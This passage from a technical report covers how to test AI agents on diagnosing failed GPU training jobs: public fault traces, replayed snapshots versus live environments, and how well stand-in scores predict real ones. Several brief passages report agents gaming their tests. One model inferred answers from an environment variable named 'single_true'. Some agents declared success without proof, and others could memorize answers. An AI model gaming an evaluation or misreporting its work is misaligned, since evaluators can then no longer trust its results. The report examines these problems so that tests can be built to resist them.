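| Suspect batch on an older, healthy checkpoint | High loss | Normal loss | Normal loss |
| Ordinary batch in its place | No spike | Spike often comes later | Spikes continue at unrelated steps |
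| Same checkpoint and batches on other GPUs | Same spike | Same spike | No spike |

The first row follows from the order of a training step, which calculates the loss before it updates the weights. The second row can mislead, because one rank may have read all the bad text. A lack of warning is also weak evidence, since the gradient norm in K2-Horizon's largest model gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike.

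To test whether hardware caused the spike, the agent can restore a checkpoint from before the spike and replay the same batches on the four unused GPUs. If the spike disappears, the original hardware is the likely cause. If it returns, the agent can run the suspect batch through an older checkpoint to help determine whether the cause was bad data or a high learning rate.

Megatron has an experimental version of the hardware probe, which repeats a suspicious calculation on the same GPU. A different answer indicates a transient error. If the answer is the same, the job can restart on another GPU, where a different answer indicates a persistent fault in the first GPU and a matching one means the result was correct for its input. NVIDIA leaves the check for unexpectedly large losses off by default, and its standard threshold is ten times the largest loss observed. One K2-Horizon spike from about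 0.9 to 5.4 would have been too small to trigger it.

The replay is conclusive only if training is deterministic. Otherwise a spike caused by the learning rate may also vanish on a second attempt, as happened once in the six K2-Horizon attempts. Zheng and colleagues found that deterministic training at ByteDance kept step times within 0.01% of normal.

The checkpoint must also be clean. If a faulty GPU damaged the weights before the job saved them, healthy GPUs will reproduce the spike, which wrongly suggests that hardware wasn't the cause. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when a visible error occurs once in 10,000 steps, it can contaminate ten or more checkpoints. The agent should therefore repeat the replay from an older checkpoint before it rules out hardware, even if the GPU has passed a stress test.

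The tester should check the answer key by removing each supposed cause and rerunning the job. If either cleaner data or a lower learning rate prevents the spike, both contributed, and an agent that names only one deserves partial credit. An agent that names the right cause without running a probe that could have proved it wrong should also lose points, because it would be right a third of the time by guessing.

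## Public cluster traces and failure studies as replay material

Testers can inject only the faults they have thought of. Records of real failures can include others, and companies and research centres have published data on millions of jobs. A tester could give an agent one of these records and ask what went wrong, if the record contains enough evidence to answer.

The material falls into three grades:

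- Job records show when each job started and ended, how many GPUs it used and whether it failed.
- Hardware logs show errors on individual GPUs or servers, such as the XID errors from NVIDIA's driver.
- Rank-level evidence shows what each rank was doing, through call stacks, communication records or profiles.

An engineer needs rank-level evidence to explain a watchdog timeout, because the other two grades of evidence don't show which rank missed a collective. Most public data consists of job records.

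### Millions of jobs and no causes

Companies released most of the large traces for research on job scheduling. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes the Acme trace from Shanghai AI Laboratory and compares it with Microsoft's Philly, SenseTime's Helios and Alibaba's PAI. Only Acme comes from clusters dedicated to language models. In all four traces, most jobs ran on a single GPU, so they could not hang waiting for another rank.

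Alibaba has since released two more traces. Alibaba Cloud's *alibaba lingjun dataset 2023* covers two weeks of training jobs on more than 800 servers. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came with the largest release so far, a trace of 14 million jobs on 155,410 GPUs that includes each job's type, priority and resource use. But training makes up only about a fifth of the workload, and the trace leaves out the pre-training of very large models, which usually runs on separate clusters.

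About 40% of Acme's jobs failed, so the trace offers many failures to choose from, but it contains little about each one. A sample row in *AcmeTrace*, Shanghai AI Lab's public repository, describes a 64-GPU job that failed eight seconds after it started on 17 May 2023. The row gives the job's size, its times, an anonymized user name and the end state "FAILED", which covers both internal and external errors. A typing mistake, a missing file or a faulty GPU could have produced the same row.

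The repository also has about 80 GB of measurements, including each server's processor use every 15 seconds. The job table records how many servers each job used, but not which ones, so an agent can't look up how those servers behaved before a job failed.

The missing evidence did exist. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory used the jobs' printed output to study failures and profiled some jobs in detail. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models*, the clusters at Microsoft, SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory have the complete source code and logs of every job. Companies probably withhold this material because it would reveal how they train their models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected their own trace, Mars, which includes code and logs, but it isn't clear whether outsiders can get it.

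### Hardware logs

StepFun's *InfiniteHBD-Trace* is the most useful public hardware log for this purpose. It covers 400 servers from a cluster that pre-trains language models, for 348 days from 30 March 2024. Each entry gives the server, the time a fault began or ended, and a label such as "GPU xid Error". In StepFun's printed example, the server returned to service after 6.7 hours. The published percentages imply 584 faults in total. Of these, 24.66% are labelled "Unknown Error" and another 16.61% "Stress Test Failure", which identifies the test but not the broken part. The trace does not record what the training jobs were doing.

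Two larger studies have published their findings but apparently not their data. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed 202 GB of system logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They matched GPU errors with the scheduler's records of failed jobs. Of the jobs that met an error on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in one server, 66% failed. The rest finished normally because NVLink can detect a damaged message and send it again.

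*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters, where automatic health checks run every five minutes. On the larger cluster, 57% of PCIe failures occurred without the matching XID error. A hardware log can omit the error that stopped a job and contain another that did no harm, so a tester who labelled each failure with the nearest XID error would get some labels wrong.

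### The little rank-level evidence there is

The best public example, ByteDance Seed's *Artifact for Paper "Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis"* (2025), contains traces of only three slow jobs. The traces give the rank, pipeline stage, training step, type, start time and duration of every operation. The cause of each slowdown is known. Two occurred naturally, one from training sequences of uneven length and the other from a last pipeline stage with too much work, and engineers caused the third by deliberately slowing down one worker.

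Other public collections have either detailed evidence or labelled failures, but for different kinds of work. Dong and colleagues released 550 GB of per-rank profiles with LM-SimBench, but these come from controlled runs rather than failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels the causes of 705 failures users reported on GitHub, but it excludes pre-training, and only 19 of the failures were hangs.

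*GPUAlert* (2026) has 474 labelled training logs, of which 360 come from faults injected on a single V100 GPU. NCCL needs at least two ranks, so the researchers used reference error messages for NCCL failures instead of recording real ones. An agent could score well on the NCCL logs by recognizing the message.

The table sets out the main records.

| Record | Period | Size | Main contents | Cause of failure | Public |
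|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | 3 months, 2017 | 2,490 GPUs | Jobs | No | Data |
| Helios | 6 months, 2020 | 6,416 GPUs | Jobs | No | Data |
| PAI | 2 months, 2020 | 6,742 GPUs | Jobs, utilization | No | Data |
| Acme | March to August 2023 | 4,704 GPUs | Jobs, server utilization | No | Data |
| Lingjun | 2 weeks, August 2023 | Over 800 servers | Jobs | No | Data |
| Alibaba's 2026 release | 6 months, 2025 | 155,410 GPUs | Jobs, utilization | No | Data |
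| StepFun | 348 days from March 2024 | 400 servers | Server faults | Failed part, for about half | Data |
| Delta | January 2022 to May 2024 | 1,168 GPUs | XID errors, jobs | Inferred from timing | Paper |
| Meta's research clusters | 11 months | 24,000 GPUs | Jobs, health checks | Inferred from health checks | Paper |
| ByteDance Seed | Not given | 3 jobs | Every operation on every rank | Yes | Data |

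### How many failures the logs can explain

Training logs may be the easiest evidence for companies to share if they ever release more, so it matters how much an agent could diagnose from logs alone. The best available estimate comes from *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers 428 failure reports that users submitted to a large cloud platform between May 2023 and April 2024. The jobs used an average of 941 GPUs or similar chips. The average diagnosis time of 34.7 hours that engineers at Amazon cite also comes from this study.

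Of these jobs, 57.5% crashed after training had begun, 21.3% failed to launch, and 16.6% behaved abnormally, for example by hanging or slowing down. For privacy, the researchers don't give the exact share of each cause, but they rank hardware faults first and user mistakes second, ahead of bugs in the training framework and faults in the platform. Network faults were the most common hardware faults. One of the paper's summary lines contradicts this ranking by calling user faults "predominant".

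Engineers diagnosed 53.9% of the failures from training logs alone and another 36.0% by combining logs with other data, such as packet loss or GPU utilization. The logs did not help with the remaining 10.1%.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that logs alone explained about half of all reported failures. The share may be lower for failures during training, which made up 74.1% of the total. It would be 38% if logs alone explained all the failures outside training, and 73% if they explained none of them. The true figure is probably nearer 38%, because a job that fails to launch usually prints an error message.

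"Logs alone" also slightly overstates what can be diagnosed from logs. In one example, the log showed that the list of ranks was invalid, and the engineers read the configuration files to find out why. An agent with only the log could have identified the bad list but not the mistake in it. However, users typically tried to solve problems themselves before reporting them, so the reports probably leave out many easy failures.

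#### Finding the useful lines

The logs averaged 16.92 GB per failure, and the useful lines were hard to pick out. In a sample of 100 failures, only 54.8% of the useful lines had the severity level "error", while 13.6% were marked as ordinary information. Successful jobs print error messages too. Jiang and colleagues' tool, L4, therefore discards messages that also appear in earlier successful jobs with the same settings, then looks for nodes and iterations whose remaining messages are unusual.

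When hardware was at fault, L4 ranked the faulty node first in 65.8% of cases and among the top eight in 91.2%. Choosing the node with the earliest error message was right in 47.3% of cases, which would be a good minimum for an agent to beat. A tester should also give the agent the whole log, because finding the useful lines is much of the agent's task.

### Turning a slow ByteDance job into a task

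The ByteDance job with uneven sequences shows what it takes to turn a record into a test.

1. Choose the failure. Long sequences take more time to process, so in this job the slow work moved from one rank to another. The job also had a milder problem, a last pipeline stage with too much work. An agent could find the overloaded stage, which is a real fault, and stop before it reached the main cause. The job with one slowed worker would be a much easier test.
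2. Cut the record at the moment when an engineer would have been called. For a crash, this could be the first alert. A slowdown has no such obvious moment, and ByteDance Seed doesn't give one, so the tester has to pick a training step by which the job has been slow for a while and delete everything after it.
3. Remove later clues. The trace files are named after the causes, and the same folder contains a results file, a heatmap of the slow workers and a simulated timeline without the slowdown. The agent should get only the raw trace and the job's settings, under neutral file names. With a record of a crash, the tester would also remove repair notes and any sign of which node the operators replaced.
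4. Fix the accepted answer. The trace doesn't list the sequence lengths, so an agent can show that the work is uneven and that the slow ranks change, but it can only infer the reason. A full answer would say that some batches take longer than others, probably because of sequence length, and that the last stage is also overloaded. Naming only the last stage would earn partial credit, and blaming a faulty GPU would earn none.
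5. Add a healthy period. For a fault that starts suddenly, the tester can include the steps before it. Here the sequences were presumably uneven from the beginning, and the repository has no healthy job. The simulated timeline isn't a fair replacement, because the engineer would not have had it and its differences from the real one would point straight to the slow operations. A short run on the tester's own GPUs, with sequences of equal length, would at least show how much ranks normally vary.

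The resulting task is realistic but narrow. It has no logs, call stacks or temperature readings, and the tester can't supply the sequence lengths that would settle the question if the agent asks for them.

### Uncertain labels and remembered answers

Kokolis and colleagues call the attribution of failures "challenging and noisy". A watchdog timeout, for example, has several possible causes. Careful labelling doesn't remove this problem. In the L4 study, the people who classified the failure reports agreed almost perfectly, but they were classifying what engineers had written, so their agreement doesn't show that the engineers were right. Testers should prefer failures that a specific repair fixed, and should give an agent credit only for the details of its diagnosis that the repair confirmed.

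Public records may also be in a language model's training data. ByteDance's three traces have been online since April 2025, with the answers in the same folder. An agent with web search could find the answers even if the model wasn't trained on them. Because there are only three jobs, an agent could get a perfect score by repeating three short answers.

The tester can check for this by giving the agent the job's settings without the trace. If the agent still names the right cause, it may be remembering the answer, although it could also have guessed a common cause. The tester can also renumber the ranks. The copies of the model in data parallelism are interchangeable, so in the job with one slowed worker, the tester can swap the rank numbers of that worker's copy with those of another copy throughout the trace. An agent that still gives the slowed worker's original number is not using the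 trace.

Renumbering ranks and shifting dates makes memorized details less useful, but the cause of the failure stays the same. Private records and records published after the model's training cutoff are safer. Both are useful only for a limited time, because later models may train on them once they are public.

### Choosing which faults to inject

Records with too little detail for diagnosis can still show how often failures occur. StepFun's 584 faults amount to 4.2 per 1,000 servers per day, or 3.5 without the failed stress tests. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, a rate of 4.9. Lablup also cites the 419 unexpected interruptions that Meta had in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, a rate of about 3.8. The rate was 2.3 on the separate 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues describe.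 These rates are fairly close, considering that the companies counted different things.

The mix of faults varies much more. Of the 322 cases in which StepFun names a specific hardware or software problem, 49% involved GPUs, 22% network cards or cables, and 18% fans or power supplies. NVLink errors were the most common type on Lablup's cluster, with 5 of the 17 failures, but they made up only 1.7% of faults in an earlier ByteDance study. Seventeen failures are too few for a precise share, though chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Newer hardware and differences in what the two companies recorded may be part of the reason. A tester who wants to imitate a current cluster shouldn't copy the proportions from an old one.

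Faults are also concentrated in certain periods and on certain servers. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a report on a Japanese cluster, lists 21 faults in three months, 13 of them in the first month and 3 in the last. StepFun's faults affected at most 231 of its 400 servers, an average of at least 2.5 faults per affected server. At Lablup, operators sometimes kept suspect servers out of large jobs, and 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. If a tester picks a server at random for every fault, a server's history won't help the agent. Making a few servers fail repeatedly would be more realistic.

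Public fault records leave out or undercount some important problems. StepFun's trace covers faults on servers, so it can't show how often users' code causes failures. Slow servers, or stragglers, are easy to miss because they may produce no error code. Lablup didn't record how long each iteration took, and its operators noticed stragglers only when they compared separate training sessions. Testers should inject stragglers and code faults more often than they appear in these records.

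## Replayed evidence compared with live environments for testing an agent

Once a tester has evidence from a failure, whether from a public record or an injected fault, the agent needs a way to examine it. Most of the research on how to provide this concerns cloud services such as online shops, where agents diagnose broken databases and misrouted requests. Researchers in that field have tried three designs:

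- A fixed file of telemetry. In OpenRCA, the agent receives logs and measurements from an incident and can search them with its own code.
- A live system with injected faults. In AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym, the agent queries software that is running, and broken, at that moment.
- A state snapshot. In Cloud-OpsBench, the agent uses the usual diagnostic tools, but they return answers that the researchers stored during a real fault.

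*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a ticket-selling website whose payments fail because its database has become read-only. Given a fixed file, the agent searches it for messages about rejected writes. Given a snapshot or a live system, the agent works more like an engineer. It starts from the report that payments fail, looks up which services the payment service depends on, picks the order service from the list and requests its logs.

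Replayed evidence is closer to a live environment when the file is large. An agent given 17 GB of training logs, about the average in the L4 study, has to choose where to look, as it would in a live environment. But it can get the result of a connection test only if somebody ran that test beforehand, and a folder of saved results shows it which tests somebody thought worth running.

An agent can run any probe on a live system, and the system can be made quite realistic. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems and adds background noise, related failures, and failures that persist after their trigger has gone. The agents' results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure.

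In a live environment, the same injected fault can turn out differently each time. Traffic, scheduling and automatic retries affect how severe it is, how long it lasts and how many services it reaches. If one agent does better than another, it may have had an easier version of the fault. Every attempt also requires a clean restart, a warm-up period and a check that the fault has taken effect.

| | Fixed file | Live system | State snapshot |
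|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent gets evidence | Searches files | Queries the running system | Queries the usual tools, which return stored answers |
| Same evidence for every agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probes the tester didn't expect | No | Yes | No |
| Repairs that take effect | No | Yes | No |

### How Cloud-OpsBench freezes a fault

Wang and colleagues ran two demonstration websites, OnlineBoutique with 11 services and TrainTicket with 41, on a four-server cluster. Kubernetes, a program that places software on servers and restarts it when it fails, managed the cluster. They produced each case in four steps:

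1. A language model turns a general description of a fault into a plan for breaking one particular service.
2. An automated agent restores the website to a clean state, confirms that it works and injects the fault.
3. Another agent checks that the fault is active and has the expected effect. If it isn't, the first model revises the plan, up to three times.
4. The researchers run 12 diagnostic tools on everything in the system that the tools can examine, and store the answers.

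Of 800 plans, 754 passed the check, covering 57 types of fault. The check is necessary because Kubernetes can hide a fault, for example by moving a program to a healthy server. Training hardware can also hide faults, as when NVLink resends a damaged message. A tester should therefore also check that an injected fault has disturbed the job. But the check makes the collection easier than real life, because it removes faults with unstable symptoms.

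A snapshot stores an average of 599 answers for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket, and takes up less than 10 MB. With it, anyone can test an agent on the fault as many times as they like without a cluster.

#### Scoring the investigation

Each case also has an evidence graph, which sets out the facts an agent needs to establish before its answer counts as fully supported. In one OnlineBoutique case, no requests reach the currency service. Kubernetes sends requests to programs whose labels match a rule, and here the rule requires a label that the programs lack. The graph contains four facts:

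- M₁: the service has no programs behind it.
- M₂: the rule requires the label "env=production".
- M₃: the programs don't have that label.
- M₄: a configuration file shows both the rule and the labels.

The evidence is complete if the agent establishes

M₁ and [M₄ or (M₂ and M₃)]

Partial credit for "and" is the average of its parts' scores, and for "or" it is the highest of them. An agent that finds M₁ and M₂ but never looks at the labels gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, though it may still submit the right diagnosis. The graph gives credit for a fact whichever tool reveals it, so agents don't have to follow a set route.

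The main test covered eleven models. GLM-5.1 did best on OnlineBoutique, naming both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases, and GPT-5 did best on TrainTicket with 68%. However, GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases (nearly half of its correct diagnoses on that website) and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases (over two-fifths).

Wang and colleagues read 100 such investigations by three of the models. In 73, the agent stopped at a telling error message without checking its cause. In 22, it guessed between explanations that were still possible, and in 5, it found good evidence that was missing from the graph.

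An engineer with an idle cluster may reasonably stop investigating at a revealing message and act on it. But the agents in Cloud-OpsBench also received a list of the possible components and fault types, which makes guessing easier than on a real cluster. A tester should therefore publish the two scores separately.

A test that scores only the final answer can miss mistakes in the steps leading to it. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) turned recorded sensor data from buildings into 532 tasks and checked each step of the agents' work, such as whether they had queried the right sensor. Of 216 runs that failed at least one check, 123 had passed the check on the final answer. This count covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often correct answers in general rest on bad evidence.

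#### What the scores mean for newer agents and for stragglers

The accuracy figures are already dated because the comparison includes no model from the GPT-6 generation. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, thirteen months before the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GLM-5.1 is newer than GPT-5.

The software around the model also affects the results. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues allowed 50 tool calls instead of 20 steps and ran GLM-5.1 both in a simple loop and in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. On TrainTicket, Codex raised accuracy from 55% to 67% and the share of cases with complete evidence from 38% to 81%. On OnlineBoutique, it reached 86% accuracy, well above the best result in the main test.

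The results on slowdowns are the most relevant to training. TrainTicket's hardest cases were overloaded processors, delayed messages and lost packets, which slow many services while each still looks healthy. GPT-5 got none of these cases right, and the best model got 29% right.

The snapshots may be partly responsible. Agents could see measurements only as alerts, which a program raises when a value crosses a threshold. One model, Qwen3-235B, collected all the required evidence in 43% of these cases but was right in only 6%, so either it misread the evidence or the evidence didn't settle the question. A snapshot of a training job with a straggler should keep the raw timings from every rank, because an alert threshold could easily hide the slow rank.

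### Probes that nobody recorded

Replay's central weakness is that it cannot return a result for a probe that nobody ran during the incident. This is a minor problem in Cloud-OpsBench, because its 12 tools accept a limited set of requests and the researchers could run nearly all of them. The problem is larger on a training cluster, where an engineer can run any command on any group of nodes.

Small gaps add up over an investigation. Suppose an agent makes ten independent probes, and there is a 95% chance that the tester recorded each one. The chance that the agent meets no gap is

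0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about 40% of investigations would hit at least one. To get that down to 5%, the tester would need to have recorded 99.5% of the probes that agents make.

Gaps also put thorough agents at a disadvantage, because agents that make more probes are more likely to meet one. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 made about 6 probes per case and GLM-5.1 in Codex made about 17. With 95% coverage and independent probes, 74% of investigations with 6 probes would meet no gap, compared with 42% of those with 17. In practice, the probes wouldn't be independent. Most investigations would follow a familiar route and meet no gap, while an agent with an unusual idea might meet several in a row. This would be worse for the test than independent gaps, because the unusual idea may be a good one.

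When a probe is missing, Cloud-OpsBench returns an error or an empty result. But an empty result can be evidence, since a dead program writes no logs, and Wang and colleagues criticize agents for overlooking this. A tester should return a message that can't be mistaken for a symptom, such as "this test is not available", and count how often each agent receives it. Runs in which a missing probe could have changed the diagnosis should be left out of the score, as should runs with missing Flight Recorder files.

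### Actions that cannot change the past

A snapshot also can't show whether a repair works, because the stored measurements stay the same if the agent restarts the job or removes a node. It therefore can't test whether the agent checks its repairs properly, which agents often fail to do. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined 310 attempts at ITBench's live incidents by agents based on three models. Across all three, the strongest predictor of failure was poor checking, in which an agent declared success without proof. They recommend preventing an agent from finishing until, for example, an alert has cleared, which never happens in a snapshot.

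Replayed evidence can make useful repetition look redundant. Sebin and colleagues point out that engineers often query the same measurement again to see whether a service is recovering. In Cloud-OpsBench, a repeated query always returns the same answer, so the benchmark counts it as redundant. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful attempts included repeated steps.

Recording the results of possible repairs in advance soon becomes impractical. With ten possible actions at each step, a tester would have to record 1,110 states to cover every sequence of up to three actions. The tester can instead rebuild the system as it was during the incident and let the agent continue from there. For a training job, this would usually mean restoring a checkpoint on working hardware and injecting the fault again.

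#### How faithful a rebuilt incident is

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how well rerunning an agent's recorded code rebuilds the original run. They used AppWorld, a set of imitation everyday apps in which agents do tasks by writing code, and reran 71 failed runs from the beginning. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, database changes and test result. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did.

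Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed under the original settings, the first difference was in a printed expiry time, and at least 24 of these ended with the same database changes and result. Only four runs ended with different data. But Liu and Lu replayed fixed code, and a live agent might respond to the changed text by acting differently.

Hidden state is a bigger concern. Liu and Lu rebuilt one run in two ways that matched on every check, including the contents of the database. They then requested a password-reset code in both copies. The copies printed the same response but stored different data, because their random-number generators were in different states. In a second experiment on the same run, logging out blocked an older login in one copy but not in the other.

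So two copies can match in everything recorded and still respond differently to a new action. This evidence comes from a single run of an old version of AppWorld, and it doesn't show how common the problem is. Training jobs have plenty of similar hidden state, such as the position in the data, the random-number generator on each rank and the order in which GPUs add numbers. Before using a restored job as a test, the tester should restore it twice, take the same new action in both copies and compare the results.

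### A snapshot of a stalled training job

Cloud-OpsBench's method would suit a large training job well, because the tester would need the cluster only once. Suppose a job on 64 nodes, or 512 GPUs, stalls in an all-reduce because a network card in node 17 has silently stopped passing data. The tester could capture it like this:

1. While the job is stalled, save the CPU call stacks of all 512 ranks, along with the kernel logs and hardware counters of all 64 nodes. Read the counters every few seconds, so the agent can see which are still rising.
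2. Wait for the watchdog timeout and save the Flight Recorder files from all ranks. Check that none is missing.
3. Stop the job, leave the faulty card in place and run network tests on many groups of nodes.
4. Replace the card and restart the job. If it now runs normally, the answer key is probably right.

The network tests need the GPUs that the stalled job occupies, so they can run only after the job has stopped. This limits which faults the method can capture. An overheated node, for example, may cool down by then and pass every test.

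#### Replaying a search by halves

In this case the Flight Recorder files show that every rank in the process group started the all-reduce and none finished it. This rules out a missing rank but doesn't locate the fault, so the agent has to test the network. The test fails on nodes 0 to 31 and passes on 32 to 63. The agent keeps splitting the failing group until only nodes 16 and 17 remain. It can't test either one alone, because a test inside a single node doesn't use the network. Instead it pairs each with a healthy node, such as node 40, and only the pair with node 17 fails.

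To replay this search, the tester needs results for 31 groups of 4 to 64 nodes and for all 2,016 pairs, since the agent might choose any healthy partner. At 30 seconds each, running the tests one after another would take 17 hours. Tests that share no nodes can run at the same time, which cuts the total to 68 rounds, or 34 minutes. Running tests in parallel works for a card that passes no data, but tests for a slow link should run separately because they could slow each other down.

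The agent may also split the nodes in a way the tester didn't expect. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 nodes out of 64, so nobody can record them all. The tester could limit the tool to recorded groups, or calculate the missing results using the rule that a group fails if any pair in it failed. That rule works for a dead card but would be wrong for congestion, where every pair can pass and the whole group still be slow. A tool that uses such a rule is partly a simulator, so the tester should compare its results with real tests on some randomly chosen groups.

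Replaying an intermittent fault requires several recordings of each test. If a link fails one test in five, the tester should save perhaps 20 results for each test and return a different one each time the agent repeats it. With only one saved result, the agent would see the same answer every time and wrongly conclude that the link was either reliable or dead.

The tester should record the same probes for every incident, including those where a stalled data loader is at fault and all the network probes pass. Otherwise the agent can infer the kind of fault from which probes are available. Names can also reveal answers. OpenAI found that early versions of GPT-6 Astra had inferred the number of correct candidates in a protein test from an environment variable whose name contained "single_true".

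An evidence graph for this incident could require the agent to show that no rank is missing from the all-reduce, and then trace the fault to node 17 through either the network tests or an error counter that keeps rising. An agent that blamed node 17 because of one old warning in the node's kernel log would get credit for the answer but not for the investigation.

Such a snapshot would test diagnosis at a realistic scale, and a small live job with injected faults could test repair. The two tests measure different skills, so a tester shouldn't add their scores together.

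### OpenAI's own bottlenecks

A laboratory can also build a test from its past incidents. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. The problems included unexpected slowdowns, strange training metrics and subtle bugs in the code, and some had influenced the outcome of large training runs. The model received the code and the files from the original run, and had one attempt to explain the cause. The test uses the fixed-file design because the model could run code but couldn't query the system where the problem had occurred.

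GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model before it. OpenAI has since dropped the test because, according to its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions, which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say why these problems were unsolvable, but one likely reason is that the engineers who originally solved them had run experiments whose results weren't in the files.

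In a test of 20 problems, each unsolvable one lowers the highest possible score by five percentage points. To guard against unsolvable problems, Wang and colleagues kept a case only if the stored answers contained every fact the evidence graph required. A tester could also check that a training incident is solvable by asking an engineer who has never seen it to solve it with only the agent's tools.

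OpenAI's current test of this kind, which it had already used for GPT-5.5, contains 41 real bugs from its research experiments. Each one took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which is below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the bugs involved hardware or more than one node, so the score is weak evidence that the model could find a dead network card in a stalled job.

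## Whether stand-in scores predict cluster scores: methods from robotics and self-driving cars

A high score on a stand-in is useful only if the agent would also do well on a real cluster. Robotics researchers have the same problem, which they call the sim-to-real gap: a program that controls a robot arm well in a simulator may fail with a real arm. Developers of self-driving cars face it too when they use stand-ins for road tests, which are slow and can be dangerous. Both fields have measured how well their cheap tests predict the results of more expensive ones.

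A stand-in whose scores are nearly right can still rank agents in the wrong order, and one with inaccurate scores can rank them correctly. The table shows invented results for four agents.

| Agent | Real cluster | Stand-in X | Stand-in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 36% | 57% |
| B | 62% | 32% | 59% |
| C | 58% | 28% | 61% |
| D | 54% | 24% | 63% |

To choose between agents, a company only needs a stand-in that ranks them correctly, but to decide whether an agent is good enough to work unsupervised, it needs accurate scores. Stand-in X scores every agent 30 points too low, but a company could still safely use it to pick the best one. Stand-in Y ranks the worst agent first, even though its scores are never off by more than 9 points and their average is exactly right. Simulator developers report errors in iteration time on healthy clusters, which don't show whether a simulator ranks or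 scores agents correctly on diagnosis.

### SIMPLER's paired robot tests

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER. The researchers ran the same control programs, or policies, in these scenes and on real robot arms, for about 1,500 attempts in all. The tasks included picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another and opening a drawer.

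They measured agreement in two ways. The first is the Pearson correlation, *r*, which is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if they have no linear relationship. The second is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which depends on how badly the simulator misorders the policies. If policies *i* and *j* have real success rates *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ*, their violation *V(i, j)* is |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| when the simulator puts them in the wrong order and zero otherwise. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages over all *N* policies:

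MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

For stand-in Y above, the largest violation is 12 points for agents A and D and 8 points for B and C, so the MMRV is 0.10. Stand-in X has an MMRV of zero.

Neither measure is enough by itself. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that *r* is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. MMRV stays small when those rates are close, so stand-in Y's 0.10 looks good even though Y completely reverses the order. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, would be −1 for Y.

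SIMPLER did well on both of its measures. The table gives the averages for six policies on one of the two robots.

| Test | MMRV (lower is better) | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded demonstrations | 0.375 | 0.308 |
| SIMPLER with randomized scenes | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| SIMPLER matched to the real scene | 0.056 | 0.924 |

To match the real scene, the team adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements of the real arm. They also put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied the real colours and textures.

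The randomized version is based on domain randomization, a common way to train robots in simulation. The trainer varies properties such as lighting and friction so widely that the policy learns to cope with all of them, including the real world as one more variation. Li and colleagues used the idea for testing instead. They changed the look of the scene many times and averaged the results. This worked less well than matching, partly because some policies were much more sensitive than others to unfamiliar visuals.

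Making a simulator more realistic can also make it rank policies less accurately. With three policies on the drawer tasks, the simulated success rates were off by 27 percentage points before any visual matching, and the MMRV was 0.087. A real background and a realistic drawer reduced the error slightly, to 25 points, but raised the MMRV to 0.142. Both improved, to 14 points and 0.050, only when the team also matched the arm's colours. Li and colleagues suspect that a scene whose parts don't match can confuse a policy. Three policies are too few to establish this, but testers have reason to check the ranking again after every improvement to a stand-in. For example, adding realistic logs to a simulated job that still has no temperature readings might help some agents more than others.

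The most persuasive experiment tested a prediction from simulation on a real robot arm. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the arm had the wrong colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the matched arms. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more. A tester could similarly use a stand-in to predict which agent depends most on a particular log, then check the prediction by removing that log on a real cluster.

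SIMPLER's good results may not carry over to every new scene. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's results matched those of human-run tests less closely than automated tests on a real robot arm did. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SIMPLER, because AutoEval's developers had a rival method to promote and built one of the two simulated scenes themselves. But most testers would also have to build their own scenes.

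### Recorded roads and roads that react

An open-loop test runs a car's software on a recorded drive. The software chooses a steering angle for each camera image, but its choice doesn't change the next image, which was recorded as a human drove. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the software steers, so one mistake affects everything that follows.

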